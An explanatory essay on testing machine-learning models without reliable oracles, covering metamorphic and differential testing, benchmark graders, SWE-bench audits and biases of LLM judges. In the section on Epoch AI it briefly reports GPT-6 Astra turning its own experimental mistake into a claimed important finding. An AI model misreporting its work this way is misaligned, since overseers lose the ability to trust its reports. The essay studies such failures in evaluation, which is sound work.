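To measure how many faults the relations catch, Xie and colleagues created faulty versions of the code, called mutants, and ran 300 random test inputs. The relations detected 19 of 24 nearest-neighbour mutants and 20 of 26 naive Bayes mutants. The paper reports a detection rate of about 91 per cent for each algorithm, after excluding seven undetected mutants as equivalent to the original code. But Xie and colleagues judged equivalence only on these tests, which never ran the altered line in three of the seven. Counting all seven as misses gives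 79 and 77 per cent, which seems fairer.

The planted faults also show that faulty code can still predict accurately. One nearest-neighbour mutant measured the distance between two examples using only the last attribute, instead of adding up the differences in all attributes. On simulated data with clearly separated classes, its error rate was only 1.55 per cent, against 0.06 per cent for the correct program. Reordering the attributes exposed the fault by changing the prediction in 7.67 per cent of the test pairs. Five naive Bayes mutants had the same error rate as the original program, 0.07 per cent, but the metamorphic tests detected all five.

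### Relations for finished models

A relation can also expose mistakes that don't show in a finished model's overall score. *From Principles to Practice* describes a model that classifies land parcels in satellite images. Its makers checked each of four relations on 5,000 pairs of inputs. One relation required the output to move in a consistent direction as a measure of vegetation rose. The model violated it in 47.2 per cent of cases, despite strong overall accuracy.

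Most recent work concerns language models. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, reviewed 93 studies from before May 2026, of which 70 test language models or systems built on them. Some of these studies do much more than paraphrase. Drowzee takes facts from a knowledge base, derives further facts using logical rules such as negation and transitivity, and checks the model's answers and reasoning against the derived facts. ReliabilityBench, a benchmark for agents, compares the final state of the environment after two runs, so the agent may word its messages differently as long as it achieves the same result.

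Cho and colleagues ran the largest set of tests with a broad range of relations. They searched 1,024 papers, found 191 relations for language tasks in 44 of them, and applied 36 of these relations to three models: GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. In one test, GPT-4 correctly answered that a text did not settle whether a statement about a man performing was true. After a paraphrase, it answered that the statement followed from the text.

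In 561,267 tests, the models violated the relations 18 per cent of the time. The rate was 14 per cent for GPT-4, 18 for Llama 3.1 and 21 for Hermes 2. It varied far more between relations, from almost zero to 80 per cent. The models did worst when the tester swapped the two parties in a one-way relationship, such as parent and child, and expected the opposite relationship in reply. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so the rates may not apply to current models.

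A violation rate puts a lower limit on the error rate. If a valid relation requires equal outputs, each violation means that at least one of the two outputs is wrong. In 10,000 pairs with 1,800 violations, at least 1,800 of the 20,000 outputs (9 per cent) are wrong. The violation rate gives no useful upper limit, because both outputs in a consistent pair can be wrong.

### When the relation is wrong

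That lower limit assumes that the relation is valid. Turning a picture of a digit by a few degrees should not change the reading, but half a turn makes a 6 into a 9. A tester who expects the same reading after half a turn will get a false alarm from a model that reads both pictures correctly, and will pass a model that wrongly answers 6 both times. A 0 or an 8 still reads the same after half a turn, so the tester has to specify which inputs the relation covers and how large a change it allows.

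Somebody must therefore still judge what a correct program would do. Metamorphic testing requires one such judgement per rule instead of one per picture, but a mistaken rule makes every test that uses it unreliable.

Whether a relation is valid can also depend on the form of the output. Zheng and colleagues give the example of replacing "good" with "excellent" in a film review, which should leave a verdict of "positive" unchanged. If the model instead returns a score for how positive the review is, the score may rightly go up, as Cho and colleagues point out for replacing "great" with "superb". Zheng and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off between missing failures when a relation is too loose and raising false alarms when it is too strict.

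Cho and colleagues checked 967 violations by hand and judged 62 per cent to be real errors and 38 per cent to be false alarms. They drew up to three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so relations that models rarely violated counted as much as those they violated often. The false-alarm rate among all violations could therefore be higher or lower. Earlier studies of language software reported false-alarm rates from 0 to 57 per cent.

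The most common cause was the transformation. A routine meant to add a harmless spelling mistake changed "capital" to "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, which a reader might well not understand. For more complex changes, such as paraphrases, Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2, which was also one of the models under test.

Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. For free-form answers, a small language model measured how similar the two texts were, and a score below a threshold counted as a difference. This method sometimes treated "unknown" and a longer admission of ignorance as different answers. It also flagged "son" and "successor" as conflicting accounts of how Charles II was related to Charles I, although both are true. Judging whether a statement follows from a text did not cause these false alarms, because the model under test had to choose one of three fixed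 answers.

Chance variation adds to the difficulty. When Cho and colleagues ran the violating tests ten times in all, 62 per cent violated the relation at least six times, but only 28 per cent violated it every time. Because of this variation, Zheng and colleagues recommend repeating runs and comparing the results statistically.

Language models can also propose relations, which saves a lot of work. In an early trial that Zheng and colleagues review, ChatGPT suggested relations for nine programs. Some of the relations were correct, but many were vague or wrong, so experts still had to check them.

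### When the model is consistently wrong

A digit reader that answers "3" to every picture passes every metamorphic test that requires the same output before and after a change, even though it is right only about one time in ten.

Relations that require the output to change sometimes catch a model that always gives the same output. A steering model that always turns 10 degrees to the left fails the mirror test, because it should turn right in the mirrored picture. One that always drives straight ahead passes, because a steering angle of zero degrees stays zero when mirrored.

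Real models seldom give the same answer to every input, but they can be consistently wrong about some kinds of input. If the digit reader has never seen a barred seven, it may read one as a 4 whether the picture is bright, dark or slightly tilted, and a test that only compares those answers will miss the error. Zheng and colleagues describe the same weakness in tests for false statements by language models. A model that repeats a false claim however the tester words the question will pass, because its answers are consistent.

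Cho and colleagues measured how much their tests missed by using datasets that already had labels. They compared the result of each metamorphic test with whether the answer to the source input matched its label:

| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | about 53% | about 27% |
| Relation violated | about 11% | about 10% |

By these figures, the metamorphic tests missed nearly three quarters of the wrong source answers. The true share may be lower, since some tasks had several right answers and the datasets recorded only one. In another 11 per cent of tests, the source answer was right and the relation still failed, which points to an error on the follow-up input or a false alarm. Somebody has to sort the real errors from the false alarms, so Cho and colleagues seem too generous in concluding that metamorphic testing adds to labelled testing without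 human effort.

A relation also becomes less informative once developers build the model to satisfy it. In *From Principles to Practice*, developers reduced the satellite model's overall violation rate from 24.1 to 3.8 per cent, partly by training it further on altered inputs and partly by adding a rule that forces the output to obey the vegetation relation. The rule usefully prevents impossible outputs. But the outputs would now obey that relation even if the underlying model were no better, so the relation no longer tests what the model has learned.

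### Comparing different models

The other approach is to give the same input to several models and look for disagreements. Each model serves as a pseudo-oracle for the others. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to neural networks, using a search to create pictures on which the networks disagree.

The search starts with an unlabelled picture x that all the models put in the same class c. It picks one model, j, at random and tries to change that model's answer while keeping the others' answers the same. To do this, it adjusts the picture to increase

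Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λFⱼ(x)[c]

where Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that model k gives to class c, and λ sets how much weight goes to changing model j's answer. Because a neural network is a differentiable function, the program can compute which small change to each pixel increases this quantity fastest. It repeats such changes until the models disagree. The search also rewards inputs that activate neurons no earlier test has activated, a measure known as neuron coverage.

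Pei and colleagues restricted the changes so that the pictures stayed realistic. In one setting, the program could only make the whole picture lighter or darker. One of their steering models correctly turned left on a road, but when the picture was slightly darker it turned right, into the guardrail.

One study searched for inputs on which models disagreed, testing three models on each of five datasets. Starting from 2,000 MNIST digits, the search found between 827 and 1,968 disagreements for each digit-recognition model, although all three models scored above 98 per cent on the ordinary test digits. These counts are not estimates of how often the models fail in use, because the search was designed to create disagreements.

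A disagreement does not always mean an error, since two steering models may choose slightly different angles that are both safe. To decide which model is wrong, Pei and colleagues suggest taking the majority's answer as the label. When they retrained the digit readers on 100 pictures found by the search, accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than with 100 pictures from two other methods.

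Comparing models can also reveal faulty training data. Pei and colleagues trained one digit-recognition model on clean data and a second on data in which they had relabelled 30 per cent of the 9s as 1s. They generated pictures that the first model classified as 9 and the second as 1, then searched for the training pictures most similar to them. This identified 95.6 per cent of the mislabelled pictures. The method worked because only the second model had learned from the bad labels.

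### When models share their errors

Suppose two models sort 10,000 inputs into two classes, and each is wrong on 500. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on about 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 25 inputs. With two classes, models that are both wrong give the same answer, so the comparison misses those 25. In general, if they share k errors, they disagree on 1,000 − 2k inputs:

| | Independent errors | 300 shared errors |
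|---|---|---|
| Only the first model wrong | 475 | 200 |
| Only the second model wrong | 475 | 200 |
| Disagreements | 950 | 400 |
| Both wrong, so unseen | 25 | 300 |
| Share of each model's errors exposed | 95% | 40% |

Without labels, the tester sees only the number of disagreements, so a fall from 950 to 400 looks like an improvement even though both models are as inaccurate as before. The tester could not tell these models from two much better ones with independent errors, which would also disagree on 400 inputs if each were wrong on about 204, with only about 4 errors in common.

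Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a mistake that all the models make. They consider this a minor problem because developers mostly build and train their networks independently, which makes a shared mistake unlikely. But all three of the digit-recognition models in their tests learned from the same 60,000 MNIST images.

In another experiment, they trained variants of one digit reader on slightly different sets of pictures and searched for disagreements with the original. When the sets differed by a single picture, the search found none in 1,000 steps. It took about 616 steps on average to find one when the sets differed by 100 pictures, and about 257 when they differed by 10,000. Disagreements were harder to find when the training data were more similar, but that difficulty doesn't show whether either reader was right.

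Models trained on similar data learn the same wrong labels and also have the same gaps. If neither training set contains barred sevens, both readers may fail on them in the same way. Separate data would not remove every shared error, because some inputs are difficult for any model. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 pictures are misleading, and each model gets 80 per cent of those wrong and 100 of the other 9,500. Each model again makes 500 errors. Even if the models err independently on any given picture, they share about 320 errors (500 × 0.8²) on the misleading pictures and about one on the rest.

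Two models that both get a four-option question wrong can still disagree. If they picked at random among the three wrong options, they would match a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between language models when both were wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

Models from different companies can be just as similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of those. The study found no publicly stated connection between the two models. A tester who compared them would have seen them agree on a wrong answer for more than a fifth of the test. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, also found that models' wrong answers are systematically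 correlated, and used the correlations to build a taxonomy of the models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. In differential testing, replacing a weak pseudo-oracle with a better model may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to detect.

Testers can reduce shared errors by choosing models with different training data, but they need some labels to check whether this worked. They can, for example, label a random sample of the inputs on which the models agree. In the example with 300 shared errors, the models agree on 9,600 inputs and are wrong on about 3.1 per cent of them, so a sample of 300 of these inputs would contain about nine errors, compared with about one if the models' errors were independent.

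## Can automatic graders judge open-ended work?

A digit reader chooses among ten answers, but a language model asked to repair a program, summarise an article or change a flight booking can produce many acceptable outputs. Comparing each output with a single reference answer would reject most of the acceptable ones. Developers also want to score more outputs than experts have time to read. They therefore use *graders*, automatic oracles that accept any output meeting certain conditions.

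For code, the usual grader is a set of hidden tests, which run the model's program without the model having seen them. For *agents*, models that carry out tasks in many steps using software tools, a grader often checks the final state, such as whether the database now contains the right booking. Text offers nothing to run or inspect in this way, so developers commonly have another language model read it and give a verdict. They call this model a *judge*. All of these graders can make both kinds of oracle error:

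| Grader | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | A working repair fails because the tests require a particular function name | An incomplete repair passes because the tests check only part of the feature |
| Check of the final state and messages | The agent does the task but spells a required answer in another acceptable way | The agent's message contains the required number only as part of a longer one |
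| Judging model | A good answer loses because of its place in the order | The judge overlooks a mistake in an answer that it wrote itself |

### Hidden tests that reject correct repairs

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real repair tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a reported problem that the project's developers later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix. The grader then runs tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, along with tests that passed both times, which show whether the model has broken anything else. The model's code must pass all of these tests.

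In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 that seemed fair. It called this set SWE-bench Verified, and other developers soon used it. By February 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures.

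The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. In 35.5 per cent of all the tasks, the tests were too strict because they enforced implementation details that a correct repair did not need. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description did not mention. The remaining 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous flaws.

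The 59.4 per cent is a share of the audited tasks, which OpenAI had selected for being hard. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. The audit did not cover 362 of the benchmark's tasks, so the total number of flawed tasks is unknown. The flaw rate among those 362 is probably lower, because a test that rejects correct repairs makes a task look hard. For the same reason, wrong labels are concentrated among the pictures that image classifiers fail on.

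One of the strict tests comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The report was a request for one of pylint's components to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by that name, which does not appear in the report. A repair that handles type hints perfectly but gives the function a different name fails before the tests check what it does.

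A task from the mathematics library sympy shows the other main flaw. The developers had fixed three problems in one change, and their tests covered all three, but the task description covered only one. Models often fixed that problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6 per cent. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, so those tasks were evidently in its training data. An overly strict test gives a model trained on the task an advantage over one that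 solves the problem without having seen it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

### Broken tasks that models pass

Later in 2026, OpenAI also audited SWE-Bench Pro. Its tasks are longer and more realistic, but they too come from the history of existing projects. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. Agents then investigated each one by running the tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), while the engineers found 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent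 of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

A score of 80.3 per cent means that the model passed about 587 tasks. The agents and researcher rejected 200 tasks as broken, leaving 531, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. By the engineers' count, at least 105 were. Some of these passes may have been correct repairs that happened to satisfy a strict test, and others may have come from memory. Some tests also checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete repair could pass.

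The engineers considered lax tests the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), while the agents put it at 4.1 per cent (about 30). This was the largest difference between the two reviews. The earlier audit was unlikely to find lax tests because it covered only tasks that a model often failed.

OpenAI attributes many of these flaws to where the tests come from. A project's developers write tests to check one change, often after a long discussion that the task description leaves out. They have no reason to make those tests accept every other correct solution.

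### Tests written by language models

A language model can also write new tests from the task description, but it then has to supply the correct output for each input, which is the oracle problem again. Huang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nexus*, examined faulty tests that the small model GPT-4.1-nano had written for seven sets of programming problems. In every set, about 80 per cent or more of the faulty tests had a valid input but a wrong expected output.

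In their remedy, four agents with different instructions discuss the expected outputs. A model then writes a program from the description, and the agents' tests run on it. If a test fails, a model revises the expected output and tries again. On one set of problems, 57.7 per cent of the expected outputs that GPT-4.1-mini produced this way were correct, compared with 46.3 per cent for the best earlier method. The program serves as a pseudo-oracle, but a model wrote it from the same description, so it may contain the same misunderstanding as the test.

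Even a program that is known to work can mislead a tester when the input is invalid. In programming contests, for example, a tester can run a new input on a solution that the contest accepted and treat its output as correct. As Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) show in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, an accepted program may return an output even for an input that the problem does not allow. If a faulty program returns a different output, the test seems to have caught a fault.

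Liang and colleagues studied a method that creates more tests by altering the inputs of existing ones. In one experiment, the extra tests appeared to catch 11.6 percentage points more faulty programs when judged against a single accepted program. The gain shrank to 2.1 points after they removed tests on which other accepted programs disagreed. Two reviewers looked at a sample of the inputs that had caused such disagreements, and both judged an estimated 94 per cent invalid.

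### A state check that replaced the agent's work

Checking the final state avoids some of these problems, because an agent can take any route to the right result. In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer, and the agent under test answers questions and changes records in a shop's or airline's database. The grader, called a reward function, takes a fingerprint of the database as the agent left it. It then resets the database, carries out a reference solution, takes a second fingerprint and compares the two. It also checks that the agent's messages contain required strings.

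The grader never restores the agent's version of the database. This does not affect the benchmark's own score, because the grader takes the fingerprint of the agent's database before the reset. But in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, the study's own separate scorer read the database again after each session, when it contained the result of the reference solution. The scorer was therefore comparing the reference solution with itself, so even an agent that said goodbye without changing anything passed the database check.

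To correct the scores, the study replayed the recorded actions from 4,320 sessions on clean copies of the database. The success rate fell from 94.3 to 65.5 per cent. In all, 1,244 sessions changed from a pass to a failure, and none changed the other way. The size of the correction varied between agents:

| Agent | Success before correction | Success after correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
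| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

The correction moved the apparent leader to third place. The gap between first and second was too small to establish a winner before or after the correction, but the top two in the corrected ranking are both clearly ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Users of τ-bench had already reported that grading left traces in the session records. According to one report, 1,523 of 2,334 airline sessions in a public archive had the reference solution's actions appended to the agent's own. In 58 sessions, the record showed a complete reference solution although the agent had used no tools. An auditor could easily credit the agent with actions it never took.

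### Planting faults in the grader

The same study tested how well a set of eight checks could detect faults in a grader. Five checks look for side effects. For example, grading must leave the database unchanged, and a verdict must not depend on the order in which the grader scores the sessions. The other three use cases with known answers:

- an agent that accomplishes nothing must fail
- the reference solution must pass
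- a permitted alternative spelling of a required answer must pass.

The study tested the checks by planting faults in the grader one at a time. Some faults left the database altered, and others made the grader pass everything or ignore the database. The study planted each of the 21 faults in the graders for three sets of tasks, which were τ-bench's shop tasks, its airline tasks and a synthetic set. In 57 of the 63 cases, a separate comparison confirmed that the fault changed the grader's behaviour. The checks detected 54 of these 57 and raised no alarm on the grader without a planted fault.

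All three misses involved the same fault, which made the grader hide an internal error. One check was meant to test whether the grader cleaned up properly after an error, but it applied only when an error was visible. A simpler check, which graded each session twice and compared the verdicts, detected none of the 57 faults, because a faulty grader can give the same verdict every time.

The detection rate of 54 in 57 applies only to these planted faults, which the person who wrote the checks also designed. The checks missed an existing weakness in τ-bench's grader, which looks for the digits of a required number anywhere in the agent's message and so accepts 100 when the required number is 10. The method also did not work on a second benchmark, because an outside program could not reconstruct that benchmark's reference state from its records.

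### How closely judges agree with people

A judging model may choose the better of two answers, score an answer, or check it against a *rubric*, a list of pass-or-fail criteria. Developers usually justify using a judge by citing its agreement with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early, influential result in which strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time on general chat tasks.

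Automatic graders have also done well in some recent tests on specialist work. *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts score 72 research ideas on qualities such as novelty and importance. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and those of the weaker Qwen3.8-27B at 0.43. Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other only on soundness, the quality on which the experts agreed least.

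*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared judges with five experts using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. If pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The judge matched the experts' combined label 89 per cent of the time on whether an answer came from memory. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77, which implies that about half of the verdicts would have matched by chance. On this and two other questions, kappa between the judge and the experts was 0.77 to 0.84, within the range for pairs of experts.

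Judges did much worse in medicine. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists compared models' answers to questions that had come up in clinical practice, and several leading models judged the same comparisons. The judges mostly agreed with the specialists about which model was best but ranked the others differently. The two judges closest to the specialists, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, had average correlations with them of 0.467 and 0.267, while a panel of models had −0.067. The margins between models were also wider in the judges' results than in the specialists'.

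An automatic judge can seem to agree with people more than it does if a study combines several people's ratings into one label. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examined three sets of ratings, covering code summaries, descriptions of code changes and the readability of code. It removed one person from each panel and measured how well that person and the judge each agreed with the rest. Overall, the judges that had done best in the original studies agreed with the rest less than the removed person did. On summaries that people disagreed about, GPT-4-turbo had seemed better than people at judging content, but the same apparent advantage appeared in a comparison that used only human ratings.

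Combining ratings can greatly increase the measured correlation. If any two experts' scores correlate at 0.57, averaging three experts' scores removes some of their individual errors, so a fourth expert of the same quality would correlate with that average at about 0.67. A judge that correlated with the average at 0.60 would appear to beat the experts' 0.57 but would actually be worse than any of them.

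How well an automatic judge agrees with people also depends on which people do the rating. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had scored. The same judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' scores but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' combined scores were reliable, so random error does not explain the gap, and a judge 64 times larger did not close it. The experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge's scores did. The two groups apparently valued different things, so a claim that a judge agrees with human raters is incomplete unless it specifies which raters.

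### Judges of their own work

LLM judges also have biases that differ from disagreement between humans. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews evidence that they favour answers for their position or length. They also tend to favour their own answers, which is a serious problem when developers use models to compare models.

This last bias, called *self-preference*, is hard to measure because a model that writes better answers than other models should prefer its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for not separating justified preference from unfair preference.

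Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, solved this problem by using criteria that a program can check. Some were simple instructions, such as writing without commas, and others were tests that a piece of code had to pass. For each judge J and each model G that produced answers, they calculated O(J, G), the share of G's failed criteria that J wrongly marked as met. They then divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its average rate for unrelated models:

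R = O(J, J) / average of O(J, G)

If a judge misses 6 per cent of its own failures and 3 per cent of other models' failures, R is 2. If it misses the same percentage of both, R is 1.

On the code tests, R was clearly above 1 for 8 of the 12 judges. It was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct. A judge can be this accurate and still have a high R if it rarely overlooks other models' failures but overlooks its own much more often. On the simple instructions, the bias was smaller and was clear for only two judges.

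A likely cause is that a model that misunderstands a problem when writing code misunderstands it again when judging the code. This would be the same kind of shared error that makes similar models poor pseudo-oracles for each other, and it would also explain why hiding the author's name does little to reduce the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. When the judges could see which model had written each answer, the bias fell by about 8 per cent.

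Other remedies reduce self-preference more. Pombal and colleagues found much less of it when judges used rubrics or scores than when they chose between two answers. Taking the majority verdict of five judges from different model families also reduced the bias but did not remove it. Self-preference still changed models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. HealthBench has no certain answers, so this figure is measured against the majority verdict of five judges, and those judges may share some mistakes.

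Some organisations still grade by hand when the work is hard to reduce to such criteria. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare an agent's work on a freelance project with a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects, compared with 2.5 per cent for the best agent when the index began.

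The research group Epoch AI gives models its own staff's tasks and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. Astra presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A grader would need to understand the experiment to notice this mistake, because Astra's report contains a finding and data to support it.

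In the next round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's own index of model capabilities.

### Do better models make graders easier to check?

OpenAI concludes from its audit of SWE-Bench Pro that, as models improve, they can examine task descriptions, tests and attempted solutions in more depth and find flaws that were previously too expensive to look for. The audit gives this argument some support. The automatic filter narrowed 731 tasks to 286, and the engineers' most common verdict on each of those 286 was something other than "not broken".

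But the engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the audit does not show how many flaws the filter missed. The agents' review also found fewer than half as many lax tests as the engineers did. This may be because lax tests are harder to find. When a test is too strict, a correct repair fails it and the reviewer can examine that failure, but a lax test produces an ordinary pass, so the reviewer has to think of a wrong repair that the test would accept.

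More capable judges do not seem to be less biased, either. Yang, Hu and colleagues compared 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026). According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), they found that more advanced models did not show less self-preference and sometimes showed more. *InsightPro* found that stronger judges agreed more closely with experts, but a judge can agree with experts on average and still score competing models unfairly.

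The case for using better models is therefore strongest when they produce evidence that someone else can check. If a hidden test seems too strict, an agent can write a correct repair that fails it, and an engineer can run the repair. A model's judgment that a report is sound can't be checked this way, but testers can check whether the model detects planted errors. They could take a report that experts have accepted, introduce a serious error such as Astra's misread experiment, and see whether the model's score falls.

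## Is every wrong output a failure?

A perfect oracle can establish that an output is wrong, but someone must still decide whether the wrong output is a failure. In ordinary software, it usually is. Kästner points out that nobody is content with a function that computes the next day's date correctly for 99 per cent of dates. One wrong date is a bug, even if the developers decide that it isn't worth fixing. People who build and study learned models have not agreed on such a rule and use at least four definitions of failure.

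### Four definitions and one digit reader

The strictest definition counts every wrong output. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, treats all incorrect responses as failures and defines a model's probability of failure as

P(failure) = Σ w(x) P(x)

The sum covers all possible inputs x. P(x) is the probability that x occurs in use, and w(x) is 1 if the model's response to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. A model can have a probability of being wrong even if it doesn't behave randomly. For example, a digit reader may misread a given picture the same way every time, but which pictures it will receive is uncertain.

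Others judge a model over many inputs at once. Kästner says that a single wrong prediction is no reason to reject a model. According to *Developing AI Products Part 3*, the most important parts of an AI product's specification include the conditions it must work in and the level of performance it must reach there. By that standard, a model fails when it misses that level. *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2022) lists "bad performance", meaning lower accuracy than expected, as a type of failure alongside crashes and hangs.

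Safety engineers tend to judge failure by the whole system. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by experts from the aviation, railway and car industries, describes a failure as a situation in which the system no longer performs its intended function.

In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) say that many experts, whom they do not name, consider statistical error a feature of machine learning rather than a bug. They criticise this view.

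Suppose the bank requires its digit reader to be 98 per cent accurate, and the reader achieves 99 per cent. It misreads 100 of 10,000 digits. The clerk corrects 90 of these misreadings, and the other 10 each put a wrong amount on a customer's account. The bank then installs a new scanner, and accuracy falls to 97.5 per cent. The clerk now checks more cheques and corrects all 250 misreadings. The four definitions give these verdicts:

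| What counts as a failure | Old scanner: 100 misreadings, 10 uncorrected | New scanner: 250 misreadings, all corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong output | 100 failures | 250 failures |
| Accuracy below 98 per cent | None | 1 failure |
| A wrong amount on an account | 10 failures | None |
| Only errors with a cause other than statistics | None | None, unless someone blames the scanner |

The new scanner is worse by two definitions and better by another. Each definition can be useful. A developer who wants to improve the model needs the full list of misreadings, and the bank's complaints department needs to know about the wrong amounts. But a supplier who reports "no failures" because the model met its target hasn't told the bank whether any customers' accounts are wrong.

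### Errors that no reader could avoid

The claim that error is part of the method is correct for some inputs. Suppose 70 per cent of the people who draw the same slanted stroke mean a 1 and 30 per cent mean a 7. A model given only the picture does best by always answering 1, and it is then wrong 30 per cent of the time. If it instead answered 7 for a random 30 per cent of the strokes, to match the writers, it would be right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

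Statisticians call the lowest achievable error rate the *Bayes error*. For each input x, the best answer is the most probable one, so the rate is

Σ P(x) [1 − max P(y | x)]

where P(y | x) is the probability that y is the right answer for x, and the maximum is over all possible answers. If the stroke makes up 1 digit in 100 and every other digit is clear, the Bayes error is 0.3 per cent. The best possible reader would therefore misread about 30 digits in 10,000.

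This limit applies to a reader that must answer from the picture alone. The clerk can look at the rest of the cheque, including the amount in words, and often tell which digit the customer meant. If the model passed every such stroke to the clerk, the bank could avoid most of the 30 errors by checking 100 digits.

The reader in the example makes 100 errors, so the Bayes error explains fewer than a third of them. Delseny and colleagues describe three further sources of error in learning:

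- *Approximation error* arises when the chosen type of model cannot represent the right rule, whatever its weights.
- *Estimation error* arises because the training pictures are only a sample of all the pictures that could occur.
- *Optimisation error* arises when the training program settles on weights that are not the best ones for its pictures.

Engineers can often reduce these errors with a different model, more data or better training. Some error will probably remain, but calling all the other 70 misreadings inevitable is misleading.

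Cooper and colleagues worry that developers will excuse wrong outputs as unavoidable. They build on a 1996 paper by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argued that programmers escape blame by presenting bugs as a natural hazard of software. Learned models make this excuse more plausible, because some of their errors are unavoidable. Engineers distrust a model with 100 per cent accuracy, since it has probably overfitted its training data.

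Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. While it performs at that level, its developers can dismiss each misdiagnosis as one of the expected 6 per cent. If accuracy later drops, they can blame a "bug" instead of admitting that they were negligent or that the model generalises poorly. An expected error rate is a prediction of how many patients the detector will misdiagnose, and it doesn't settle whether the developers should have done better or who should be accountable to the patients.

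### How a model's error becomes a system failure

Pai counts every wrong response as a failure of the model but then calculates how many of them the system can tolerate. The example system warns pilots when an aircraft on the ground approaches a no-entry sign. A camera takes a series of pictures, and a neural network reports whether each one contains a sign. A simple rule combines 12 of these reports and determines whether to raise the alert.

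The calculation starts from the harm a faulty alert could cause. Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so the safety assessment rates a faulty alert as minor and allows one per 1,000 flight hours. Engineers divide this allowance among the parts of the system that could cause the fault, which gives sign detection a limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

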